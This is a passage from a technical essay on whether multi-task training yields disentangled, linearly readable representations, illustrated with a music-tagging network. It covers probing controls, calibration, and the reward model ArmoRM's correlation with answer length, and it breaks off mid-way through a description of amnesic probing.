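In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) turned the idea into a theorem. A system tries to locate an unknown point $x^*$ with $D$ coordinates from a series of observations. Each observation is made by adding random noise to the point and passing the result through a function, which may be complicated but never gives two different points the same output. For each task $i$, the system estimates the probability that $x^*$ lies on the "yes" side of a flat boundary, $c_i\cdot x=b_i$.

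The theorem requires that the boundaries' directions $c_i$ span all $D$ dimensions, that the observations contain some noise, and that the system be optimal, meaning that every probability it reports is exactly right given the observations. Under these conditions, the representation contains the best available estimate of all $D$ coordinates. If the output function is S-shaped, as in most yes-or-no heads, a linear decoder can read this estimate approximately. The theorem guarantees perpendicular directions for different variables only when there are many more random tasks than variables.

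It may seem odd that noise helps. Let $\mu$ be the best estimate of the point and $s$ the uncertainty that remains after all the observations. For a direction $c_i$ of length one, the correct probability is

$$\hat y_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i\cdot\mu-b_i}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s=0.1$, an estimate that lies 0.1 beyond the boundary gives a probability of 0.84, and one that lies 0.2 beyond it gives 0.98. Anyone who knows $s$ can work backwards from the probability to the distance. Without noise, both probabilities would be 1 and the distance would be lost. Each distance supplies one equation, like the ones in the two-head example, and enough different equations determine $\mu$.

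In experiments with two variables, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. A linear decoder fitted on three quarters of the space reached a median $r^2$ of 0.96 on the remaining quarter, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted on all four quarters. A perfect estimator would reach only about 0.976, because the 20 noisy observations do not determine the point exactly. With more variables, results were poor when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once the numbers were equal. Small transformers, the type of network used in language models, were nearly perfect from that point on.

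Recovery stayed good for correlated variables up to a correlation of 0.97 and dropped sharply only when the two variables were identical. For example, funk and the 1970s go together in most music collections, but a funk record from 2015 or a folk record from 1974 helps to separate them. The result suggests that a modest number of such exceptions could be enough to recover both factors, at least if their labels are accurate.

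### Mixtures and individual factors

A linear decoder can find a variable even if no single number in the representation corresponds to it. Suppose the network stores

$$h_1=0.6x_1+0.8x_2,\qquad h_2=0.8x_1-0.6x_2.$$

Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ mix soulfulness with danceability, but $0.6h_1+0.8h_2$ gives exactly $x_1$, and $0.8h_1-0.6h_2$ gives exactly $x_2$. This is recovery up to a linear mixture. Recovering individual factors is a stronger result, because each number in the representation has to match one variable, apart from order and scale. Researchers call both "disentangled", so the results of some papers seem to conflict when researchers have only measured different things.

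Accuracy cannot show whether a network's representation mixes the underlying factors or keeps them separate. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that if researchers fit linear heads with no further restriction, both kinds of representation lead to identical predictions, because the heads undo the mixing.

A linear mixture may be enough for someone who reads the music network through its heads, since each head's weights already pick out its factors. But it is not enough to say what unit 17 of the representation measures.

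Getting the same representation from every training run also doesn't guarantee that it matches the true variables. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two properties, and consistency across runs needs fewer assumptions. In general, a representation is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, up to a stated kind of change such as a linear mixture. Ten networks could all store $h_1$ and $h_2$ as above without either number measuring a single factor.

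### How many dimensions the heads need

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, found a threshold for linear recovery. They assume that the true label probabilities follow the formula

$$p(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(W^*z),$$

where $z$ contains the underlying variables. They first subtract the average row from $W^*$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rank of the result, $n'$, is the number of independent directions that matter for the labels. If the representation has at least $n'$ numbers and training reaches the best possible loss, then

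$$h(z)=Az+\nu(z).$$

The part that the head uses, $Az$, is a linear mixture of the variables. The rest, $\nu(z)$, has no effect on the head's output and can be anything.

A representation with fewer than $n'$ numbers is too small to hold a linear copy, and the best solution is generally distorted. Zhou and Klindt checked this with $n'=8$ and representations of two to ten numbers. A flexible nonlinear network always matched the label probabilities better than a linear one when the representation had fewer than eight numbers, and both matched them almost perfectly when it had eight or more.

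A head with 50 outputs depends on at most 49 directions, so the separate blocks of 256 numbers behind the labelled plot are large enough. The fully shared layer, which also has 256 dimensions, may not be. With all eight sources, seven heads have 50 outputs each and the eighth has a yes-or-no output, so the seven could together need up to $7\times49=343$ dimensions. This is an extrapolation, because the theorem covers a single softmax. The natural way to extend it to seven heads is to stack their matrices and take the rank of the result.

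The figure of 343 is also an upper bound, and the true requirement may be much lower. One reason is that sources overlap: tags for songs and tags pooled by artist must have many directions in common. Another is that years and tempos are single numbers. With the two bell curves from the earlier example, centred on 1974 and 1982, the weights of a song from year $v$ satisfy

$$\log\frac{z_1}{z_2}=\frac{1978-v}{2}.$$

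For 1976 this is 1, which gives the earlier weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The right-hand side is a straight line in $v$, so one dimension is enough for both weights. If the curves have different widths, a term in $v^2$ appears, and two dimensions are enough for all 50 curves. With two dimensions each for years and tempos and 49 each for the other five sources, the total is 249, just under the limit.

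That count assumes that the audio reveals the exact year and tempo. When it doesn't, the ideal prediction is an average over several possible years, which can require more dimensions. It is therefore unclear whether the fully shared network was too small. If it was, that could be one reason it showed no clear gain from extra sources.

### What it takes to get one unit per factor

A linear mixture can be undone if some constraint favours the unmixed version. In one of their theorems, Zhou and Klindt require the activations to be non-negative and as small as possible for a given amount of variation. For a song with $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=0.3$, the mixture above gives $h_2=-0.02$, which violates the first requirement. A mixture with only positive weights meets that requirement, but its average activity is higher for the same variation, so the second requirement favours the unmixed version.

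The theorem also requires that the number of units equal the number of variables, and that the variables be non-negative and follow a particular distribution. There is no reason to expect the music network to meet these conditions. Nobody knows how many variables underlie a collection of pop songs, and the number is unlikely to match the network's 256 units.

Lachapelle and colleagues restrict the heads instead. They assume that each task depends on only a few variables, and they train every head to use as few numbers from the representation as possible. A head that outputs $x_1$ needs one weight of 1 if the representation is unmixed, but weights of 0.6 and 0.8 if it is the mixture above. The sum of absolute weights is 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so a penalty on that sum favours the unmixed representation. The sum of squared weights is 1 in both cases ($0.36+0.64=1$), so a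 penalty on squared weights favours neither. If the small general penalty on large weights in the music study was of this common squared type, it would not have separated the factors.

The theorem assumes an unlimited number of tasks with enough variety. For each variable, the tasks that do not use it must together use all the others. With soul, tempo and loudness as the variables, three groups of tasks would satisfy this: some that depend on soul and tempo, some on tempo and loudness, and some on soul and loudness. If tasks only ever used tempo and loudness together, no task could separate them and they might stay mixed in the representation.

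Unlike many results of this kind, the theorem allows the variables to be correlated. Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, where each label depended on a few of the picture's variables. The method recovered individual variables well even when they were strongly correlated, but only for some strengths of the penalty. Choosing the strength is hard in practice, because one can't tell from accuracy on new data which setting has separated the variables.

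Another option is to leave training unchanged and unmix the representation afterwards. Independent component analysis searches for directions whose values are statistically independent. When Nelson and colleagues applied it to a large model of microscope images, it separated biological differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches. However, in tests by Lachapelle and colleagues, a version of this method did much worse when the variables were strongly correlated, so it is risky for factors like funk and the 1970s, which tend to occur together.

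### How far trained networks get

Networks that train on several tasks without any of these additions do separate the variables better, though far from completely. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, created ten artificial tasks for each of three image collections. Each task was to predict the output of a random network that had received the picture's true variables. One of their measures holds a single true variable fixed, finds the number in the representation that varies least, and checks how well this number identifies the variable:

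| Training | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task (average of ten networks) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Ten tasks, one joint head | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Ten tasks, separate heads | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Training on ten tasks helped on all three datasets, and separate heads, as used for music, helped more than a joint one. The ten-task representation also kept more information about the images. When Maziarka and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the dSprites images, the error was 36 with the ten-task representation and 326 with a single-task one.

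The ten-task networks did less well on a stricter measure, the mutual information gap, scoring at most 0.08. This measure compares the two numbers in a representation that are most informative about a variable. It is 1 when a single number holds all the information and 0 when the two hold equal amounts. The low scores are compatible with Johnston and Fusi's high ones, because their tests do not penalise mixing. A perfect linear mixture could get full marks on their tests and nearly zero on the mutual information gap.

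Maziarka and colleagues also used multi-layer heads, which can untangle a complicated representation themselves and so put less pressure on the shared layers to be simple. The single-layer heads in the music study are closer to what the theorems assume.

Even linear recovery can be incomplete, because a concept's direction may differ between contexts. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures this difference. In music, for example, one could subtract the average representation of other songs from that of soul songs, first among old recordings and then among new ones, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two resulting directions. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same. In an image network trained on Shapes3D, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

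For a simple linear network with two yes-or-no concepts, they derived where training ends:

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the variation in the inputs that depends on the combination of the concepts, divided by the variation that depends on the concept of interest alone. $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the labels. If both ratios are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. If no variation in the labels depends on the combination of the concepts, then $\nu_y = 0$ and the final cosine is 1 for any value of $\nu_x$.

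Some music tags combine factors. "Neo-Soul" applies only to songs that are both soul and fairly recent, so training a head to predict it encourages the network to represent new soul differently from old soul. Yang and colleagues solved a much simpler case than a music network, but their formula suggests that such tags could make the direction for soul differ between new and old songs, even if every listener used the tags correctly.

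Extra tasks can also narrow down the possible explanations of how a network computes its answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list possible explanations exhaustively. In one network trained only to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs was on, they found 85 different parts that could each do the job alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. Training networks on several logical functions at once reduced this ambiguity without removing it. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, then showed no significant further change. Knowing that soul is recoverable from the music network would therefore still leave many possible explanations of how the network computes it.

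### How well noisy tags fit the assumptions

Music labels are in one respect better than the theory requires. The representations in Johnston and Fusi's networks collapsed onto a line because the networks only had to produce one yes-or-no answer. A tag head predicts 50 weights, so even a network trained on tags alone has to keep a good deal of information. Adding years and lyrics helps mainly if they vary in ways that tags do not.

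Even many outputs can miss factors of interest. Johnston and Fusi expect only the variables that the tasks depend on to get a simple layout, with the others still present but harder to read. None of the eight music sources is specifically about instruments, so the theory gives no reason to expect a clean direction for "saxophone", except to the extent that saxophones are associated with certain genres or periods.

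The noise also differs. In the theorem by Vafidis and colleagues, it affects the observations, and the system learns to output exactly the right level of uncertainty, whereas in music much of the noise is in the labels. Vafidis and colleagues show that if errors in different tasks are independent and average out to zero, their effect shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it. But tag errors are unlikely to be independent. An obscure song may have none of the tags "soul", "funk" and "disco" because hardly anyone has tagged it. If obscure songs also tend to be poorly recorded, the network can learn to predict low weights from poor sound quality, and adding more tag factors would repeat the mistake.

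Some errors come from the targets themselves. As the three-tag example showed, two sets of factors can fit the same tags equally well. A network can learn either set, so even if it accurately recovers the set it was given, that is not evidence that the set was the right one.

The theorems also require perfect training, and no music network predicts its targets perfectly. The experiments suggest that small departures may do little harm, but nobody can say in advance how small they have to be for 50 tag factors and an unknown number of underlying variables.

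Researchers could repeat the half-space test on music by fitting a linear probe for soul on the representations of songs from before 1990, using labels from expert listeners, and testing it on later songs. Running this on the released networks, with representations of the same length, would show whether networks trained on more sources do better than those trained on tags alone. If the probe works on the older songs but fails on the later ones, "soul" on a plot means something different in each period, even if the head's average accuracy is high.

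## Checking predicted factors against held-out labels and controls

The word "soul" on a plot can be wrong for many songs, even if the network stores soul as a single clean direction. How often it is right depends on how well the tag head predicts the factor outside the training set. Kim and colleagues trained on 41,841 clips and set aside 4,649 for validation, so they could have measured this. But they used the validation clips mostly to watch for overfitting and published no score for any single factor. The network behind their plot did better than 95% of their other networks on GTZAN, the collection shown in the plot. That ranking comes from a genre classifier they trained on top of the representation, so it does not test the heads that supplied the printed terms.

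### A separate score for each factor

A total over 50 factors can hide complete failures on some of them. Each factor therefore needs its own score and a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline ignores the audio and predicts the training set's average distribution, $\bar z$, for every song. For factor $k$, with songs indexed by $i$, the score is

$$R^2_k=1-\frac{\sum_i(z_{ik}-\hat z_{ik})^2}{\sum_i(z_{ik}-\bar z_k)^2}.$$

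The score is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for the baseline, and negative for anything worse. Raw errors can be misleading because they can be low even when the predictions don't distinguish a soul ballad from a death metal track. Suppose 5% of songs have a weight of 0.4 on a factor and the rest have none. The average weight is 0.02, and predicting 0.02 for every song gives an average error of only 0.038.

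Printing a term turns the weight into a yes-or-no decision, which is hard to get right for rare factors. Suppose a factor applies to 50 songs out of 1,000, and the plot shows its term whenever the predicted weight passes a threshold. If the threshold catches 60% of the true cases and lets through 10% of the other songs, the plot shows 30 correct terms and 95 wrong ones:

$$\frac{30}{30+95}=0.24.$$

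The printed term is right only 24% of the time, even though 885 of the 1,000 decisions are correct overall. Never printing the term would get 950 right. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3% for the printed term to be right half the time.

The same head looks better in a collection where the factor is more common:

| Songs with the factor | Correct terms per 1,000 songs | Wrong terms per 1,000 songs | Printed terms that are right |
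|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 40% | 240 | 60 | 80% |

Rare factors also leave few cases to test. A factor that applies to 2% of the 4,649 validation clips has about 93 true cases, so if the head finds 60% of them, that estimate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A factor that applies to 0.2% has about nine cases, and the uncertainty grows to about 30 points. A poor score on nine clips is therefore weak evidence that the head has missed the factor. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes this point about linear probes and derives a threshold for when a failed detection is meaningful.

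The factor heads also need training and test sets that share no artists. If an artist has songs in both sets, the network can do well on the test songs by recognising the artist's sound. The problem is worst for the source that pools tags by artist, because all of an artist's songs share one target, so a test song's target has already appeared in training. Kim and colleagues kept artists separate in this way for two of their genre datasets.

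Scoring concepts one by one is practical even for thousands of them, and it reveals failures that an average would hide. In *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022) treated 3,635 playlists from the streaming service Deezer as concepts. For each playlist, they fitted a classifier to the representation of a frozen music network and tested it on a held-out fifth of the tracks. The average accuracy was 83.8%, but 192 concepts fell below 70%, and the researchers dropped them. Among these were film soundtracks and new releases, playlists whose tracks have little in common as sound. The classifiers also could not tell Japanese jazz from British jazz, which differed mainly in the language of the singing.

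### Comparing predictions with the raw tags

pLSA supplies both the target and the topic terms used to name the factor, so a high $R^2_k$ is not independent evidence for the name. If pLSA has merged two unrelated things, the head can still learn the mixture perfectly.

Researchers can use the raw tags to check each word in a factor's name separately. For the factor "fun, catchy, happy, Favorite", they can measure how well the predicted weight ranks songs tagged "happy" above songs without that tag, then do the same for "Favorite". A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a random song with the tag gets a higher weight than a random song without it; guessing gives 0.5. If "happy" scores 0.75 and "Favorite" scores 0.52, the head detects cheerfulness, and "Favorite" should be left out of the factor's label in the plot.

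Back-mapping lets researchers test predictions over the whole vocabulary. They take held-out songs and calculate the average log probability that the predictions give to the tags listeners used. The tags' overall frequencies provide a floor for comparison, and the original pLSA weights provide a rough ceiling. Suppose the averages are −8.0 for the frequencies, −7.4 for the head and −7.0 for pLSA. The pLSA factors improve on the frequencies by 1.0, and the head achieves 60% of that improvement from audio alone. Researchers should fit each song's pLSA weights to half of its tags and score all three methods on the other half, so that pLSA isn't scored on tags it was fitted to.

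A missing raw tag may only mean that nobody added it. In the rare-factor example, listeners might play the 95 songs whose terms seemed wrong and decide that 40 of them are soul. The term would then be right for 70 of 125 songs, or 56%. The listeners would also have to play a sample of songs without the printed term, because some of those may be untagged soul that the head missed.

### Calibration and labels from other people

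Songs with a predicted soul weight of 0.6 should have an average target of about 0.6, a property called calibration. To test it, researchers group held-out songs by predicted weight and compare each group's average prediction with its average target. If songs with predictions near 0.6 have an average target of 0.35, the head's predictions are too high in that range.

An ideal head is calibrated because it predicts the average target of songs that the network represents in the same way. In practice, training can fit a head to accidental details of the training songs, which makes its predictions for new songs too confident. Kim and colleagues trained every network for 200 epochs, so some heads may have overfitted more than others.

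Calibration alone is not enough, because predicting the average for every song is perfectly calibrated on similar data. Let $m=\mathbb E[z\mid\hat z]$ be the average target among songs with the same prediction. The squared error then splits into

$$\mathbb E(z-\hat z)^2=\mathbb E(\hat z-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(z)-\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error. The last is the variation in the targets that the predictions explain, which is zero for a constant prediction. Rescaling the predictions can reduce the calibration error but can't increase the explained variation.

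A head that is calibrated on one collection may be badly calibrated on another, for the same reason that the 24% in the table became 80%. Labels from a different group of people provide a further test, since those people don't share the first group's habits. The music study already has such labels from the Dutch music library's experts, so researchers could check whether songs with high soul weights come from albums the experts filed under soul. This check works only for a network that was not trained on the library's genres. GTZAN's genre labels allow a rougher test on the clips in the plot, such as whether the metal factor gets more weight on the metal clips than on the others.

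### Linear probes and control tasks

The output heads can only be tested on what they learned to predict. To ask whether the representation also holds something else, such as the presence of a saxophone, researchers use a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, it predicts the probability

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ by minimising

$$-\frac1N\sum_i\big[y_i\log p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big]+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

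Here $y_i$ is 1 for songs with a saxophone and 0 for the others. The last term discourages large weights, and researchers choose $\lambda$ on validation songs before they test the probe on a third set. Afchar and colleagues fitted their playlist classifiers by logistic regression this way. For rare properties, balanced accuracy is a better score than plain accuracy. It is the average of the accuracy on songs that have the property and the accuracy on songs that don't, so the head in the rare-factor example scores 0.75, while a rule that never prints the term scores 0.5.

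The plotted network represents each song with 1,280 numbers, so the probe has 1,281 parameters. With only a few hundred labelled songs, it could fit almost any labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation already contains.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's success could come from memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context as a vector, for 45 parts of speech. Their control task gave each distinct word one random part of speech for all its occurrences. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

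| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one. Its extra flexibility also caused a new kind of mistake. It often labelled the singular "Systems" in a company's name as plural, perhaps because it combined the final "s" with the signs of a proper name. Shrinking the hidden layer helped a good deal, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help consistently.

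In music, researchers can assign random labels by artist instead of by word. They label each artist "soul" or "not soul" at random, apply that label to all of the artist's songs, and put some of those songs in the training set and some in the test set. If the probe gets 85% on real soul labels and 80% on random ones, it could be doing little more than recognising artists. If all of an artist's songs go in the same set, memorising artists doesn't help, and the probe should get about 50% on the random labels.

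*Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on the random-label control. It tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other evidence had indicated that it was the most selective. The control assumes that the representation contains no information about the random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. But a representation that preserves the identity of each word makes any labelling of words easier to learn. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect the representation, so it is safest to treat it as a warning rather than as a measurement of the probe alone.

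*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines three controls. It shuffles the training labels, replaces each internal vector with 64 random combinations of its numbers, and fits a classifier to short strings of letters from the text without using the language model. *Excess Separability* (2026) similarly requires a comparison with the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences. For a soul probe, this could be a classifier that gets only the loudness and the average energy in each frequency band. If it scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network has computed anything beyond these simple features.

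When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form, which a nonlinear probe can test for. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), where a linear probe had done badly, a probe with a hidden layer did no better (0.525 against 0.560 in one case). The linear probe therefore probably didn't fail because it was linear, though the information could still be present in a form that neither probe can read.

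### Untrained networks as a baseline

Probes, like feature names, can score well on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech. The second layer of the trained model reached 96.6%, so training barely changed the probe's accuracy. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe seems to have relied more on recognising individual words when applied to the untrained network.

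*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because the analysis did not correct for the thousands of places tested. For a neural network, researchers repeat the whole analysis on $B$ copies with random weights and calculate

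$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 copies, of which two match the trained network, $\hat p$ is $3/21=0.14$. If none matched, $\hat p$ would be $1/21=0.048$, the lowest value 20 copies can give, so a convincing result needs more copies.

The study applied the test to BERT with 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. A third experiment predicted the location of places from their names. The word vectors at the model's input gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layer.

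The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it survives random processing. The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. Showing that soul is readable from this representation requires only a comparison with guessing and a check for memorisation, but showing that the network learned to represent soul requires a clear advantage over untrained copies.

Kim and colleagues included an untrained network in their transfer tests. Nearly all the single-source networks beat it, and the few exceptions were trained on tempo or on recognising excerpts from the same track. They did not make the same comparison for the factors in the plot. It would take little compute, because only the probe would need training.

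### Reading tag factors from the lyrics block

Researchers can test whether the plotted network's five blocks hold different information by fitting probes for every source's factors to every block, which gives a five-by-five table of scores. If the blocks are specialised, the scores on the diagonal will be much higher than the rest.

The network has to predict a song's vocabulary from its sound, and genre is an obvious clue because soul and death metal songs tend to be about different subjects. The lyrics block may therefore contain a good soul factor simply because knowing that a song is soul helps to predict its lyrics.

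Sevetlidis trained a network to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, then fitted linear probes to its representation for 39 other attributes. The representation contained a great deal of information besides smiling. The AUC was 0.975 for wearing a hat, 0.973 for glasses and 0.949 for sex, though only 0.680 for big lips. The network had started from weights trained on general images, so some of this information may be left over from that stage.

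Researchers also fit a probe to both blocks together, because separate scores can't show whether the blocks hold the same information about soul. Suppose the probe for soul has an $R^2$ of 0.45 on the tag block, 0.30 on the lyrics block and 0.46 on the two combined. The lyrics block then contains a good deal about soul, but hardly anything that the tag block lacks. If the combined score were 0.60, each block would hold information about soul that the other lacks. The comparison should include an untrained block of the same length, because extra numbers can raise a score by themselves.

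### What predictions can't reveal about a representation

These measurements are necessary even when predictions are good. In Sevetlidis's construction, the head ignores information appended to the representation, so a probe's results change while the predictions stay the same.

A fiber is the set of all representation-and-head pairs $(h,c)$ that make the same predictions. The predictions determine a property of the representation if and only if that property is the same for every pair in the fiber. If two pairs in the fiber differ in the property, nobody can work out from the predictions which pair they have, but if all the pairs agree, the predictions determine the property.

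Sevetlidis tried the construction on the smile network. When he appended an attribute's true value to the representation, the AUC for that attribute rose to 1.000, an average gain of 0.137 across the 39 attributes, and no smile predictions changed. Appending a random number instead left the AUC almost unchanged. The perfect scores were guaranteed because the representation contained the answer, so this experiment illustrates the proof but does not show how ordinary training behaves.

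His second study, which is closer to practice, uses the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background shows either water or land. He trained networks in five ways, with ten random seeds each, and chose settings that gave similar accuracy and loss on validation data. He then probed the representations for the background and measured their effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a representation varies.

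| Training method | Bird accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group | Background probe | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Bottleneck with added noise | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Penalty for reacting to altered images | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Grouping images by label | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

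The bird accuracies are within 1.3 points of one another, but the effective rank ranges from about 36 to about 2, a difference no one could have inferred from the predictions. Representations with less information about the background also did not do better on the worst combination of bird and background, but the standard deviation between seeds was 7.6 to 11.9 points, so the differences in those results may be due to chance. The five methods do not make identical predictions, so this study supports the theorem only by analogy.

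Each music head depends on at most 49 directions in its 256-number block, so the block can change in at least 207 other directions without affecting the head's tag predictions. Those directions may hold information the head doesn't use, such as release dates or studio noise, or they may hold nothing.

Claims about the head's own output hold for every pair in the fiber, because they concern only predictions. Examples are "The tag head gives this song a soul weight of 0.7" and "its soul weights have an $R^2$ of 0.4 on new songs". The claim that something correlated with soul is readable from the representation also holds for every pair, because the head computes its soul weights from the representation. Claims that go further need direct measurement, for instance that the tag block contains nothing about the release year, that it has few dimensions, or that songs lie close together because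 they share a genre. The recovery theorems in the previous section do support conclusions about representations, but only under added assumptions that exclude most of the alternatives.

### Reward models and correlated ratings

The same questions arise for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. An ordinary reward model gives one number with no explanation. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model called ArmoRM that first predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They froze a language model and fitted a single linear layer to its final representation, so the 19 named outputs are linear probes. A small network then weights each rating according to the user's request.

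The aim was to let developers see and correct biases, such as an answer's score coming 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. But this works only if the helpfulness output doesn't itself measure length, and Wang and colleagues found that most of their ratings were highly correlated with verbosity.

An example shows how misleading the usual test can be. Let human ratings of helpfulness have a correlation of 0.80 with length. An output that measured only length would then have a correlation of 0.80 with helpfulness on new answers, which most people would accept as success. The partial correlation removes the part that length explains. For a prediction $P$, helpfulness $H$ and length $L$, it is

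$$r_{PH\cdot L}=\frac{r_{PH}-r_{PL}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PL}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}}.$$

If the prediction has correlations of 0.82 with helpfulness and 0.95 with length, its partial correlation with helpfulness, controlling for length, is $0.06/0.187=0.32$. The prediction contains a little information about helpfulness itself, but most of its correlation with helpfulness comes from length. Comparing answers of equal length would show this more directly. For music, researchers could score the soul head separately within each decade to see how much of its success comes from recognising the sound of the 1970s.

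Wang and colleagues dealt with verbosity by subtracting it from each rating:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

They chose $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction may not hold elsewhere. Suppose both ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8 on the reference data, so that $\lambda_i=0.8$ gives zero (using the ordinary correlation; Wang and colleagues used one based on ranks). On new data where the correlation is only 0.5, the adjusted rating has a correlation of

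$$\frac{0.5-0.8}{\sqrt{1+0.64-0.8}}=-0.33$$

with verbosity, and now favours short answers. The subtraction can also remove something real, since some questions need a long answer.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The ordinary reward model that supplied its frozen part, which is the same size, scored 83.6. This is good evidence for the combined score but no evidence for the 19 names, because the benchmark doesn't test them separately. Later users have still relied on the names. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), for example, adopted ArmoRM partly because it produces "interpretable reward signals", which it takes to cover qualities such as coherence and relevance.

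Examining the model's internals has not so far separated helpfulness from verbosity. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how ArmoRM's preference between two answers forms from layer to layer. On average, the preference settled 73% of the way through the network for pairs that test helpfulness and 68% for pairs that test verbosity. The spread within each group was about 25 percentage points, so depth is weak evidence of which quality the model is responding to.

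Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, worked out when developers can in principle separate an unwanted influence, such as length, from other hidden variables. If developers can measure length, they can recover the hidden variables that are independent of it, provided that changes in length affect the remaining variables strongly enough. If they can't measure it, they can use differences between raters. Suppose one rater's scores depend on variables 1 to 4 and another's on variables 3 to 5. Developers can then recover the shared part, variables 3 and 4, under assumptions adapted from Lachapelle and colleagues' work on sparse heads.

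The shared part is the intended quality only if every rater cares about all of that quality and no unwanted influence affects them all. If every rater prefers long answers, length is in the shared part too, and we cannot distinguish it from helpfulness using the ratings alone. Similarly, if everyone who tags a song "soul" is partly responding to the warm sound of old studio tape, more tags from the same listeners will only reinforce the mistake. New recordings of soul songs made with modern equipment would help separate the genre from the tape sound.

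## Testing whether the model relies on the named factor

Even if the soul factor predicts well and has an accurate name, a recommender may ignore it. Suppose a music service freezes the network and trains a recommender on its representation. The computation then has two branches:

- audio → representation → tag head → soul weight of 0.7
- audio → representation → recommender → a score for each listener

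The model doesn't use the soul weight to compute the scores, so if an engineer overwrote the 0.7 with 0, every recommendation would stay the same. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out that in multi-task models generally, editing one head's output cannot change another's. The soul weight describes the song, but it helps to explain a recommendation only if the recommender uses the information that the weight is based on. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the representation that both branches share.

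### Removing what the tag head reads

The tag head computes its soul score as $w\cdot h+b$. Let $u$ be the vector $w$ scaled to length one. Subtracting the part of the representation that lies along $u$ gives

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u.$$

The soul score is now $b$ for every song, and researchers can measure how much the recommendations change when the recommender gets $h'$ instead of $h$.

If altering the vectors doesn't change the recommendations, the recommender may still use soul. The representation could contain a second number that tracks it, which the tag head doesn't use but the recommender does. Researchers therefore fit a new linear probe to the altered vectors, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear probe can predict soul better than guessing.

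Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a full test and applied it to the language model BERT. To check whether BERT uses a word's part of speech when it predicts words, they went through five steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for part of speech, to confirm that the information is there.
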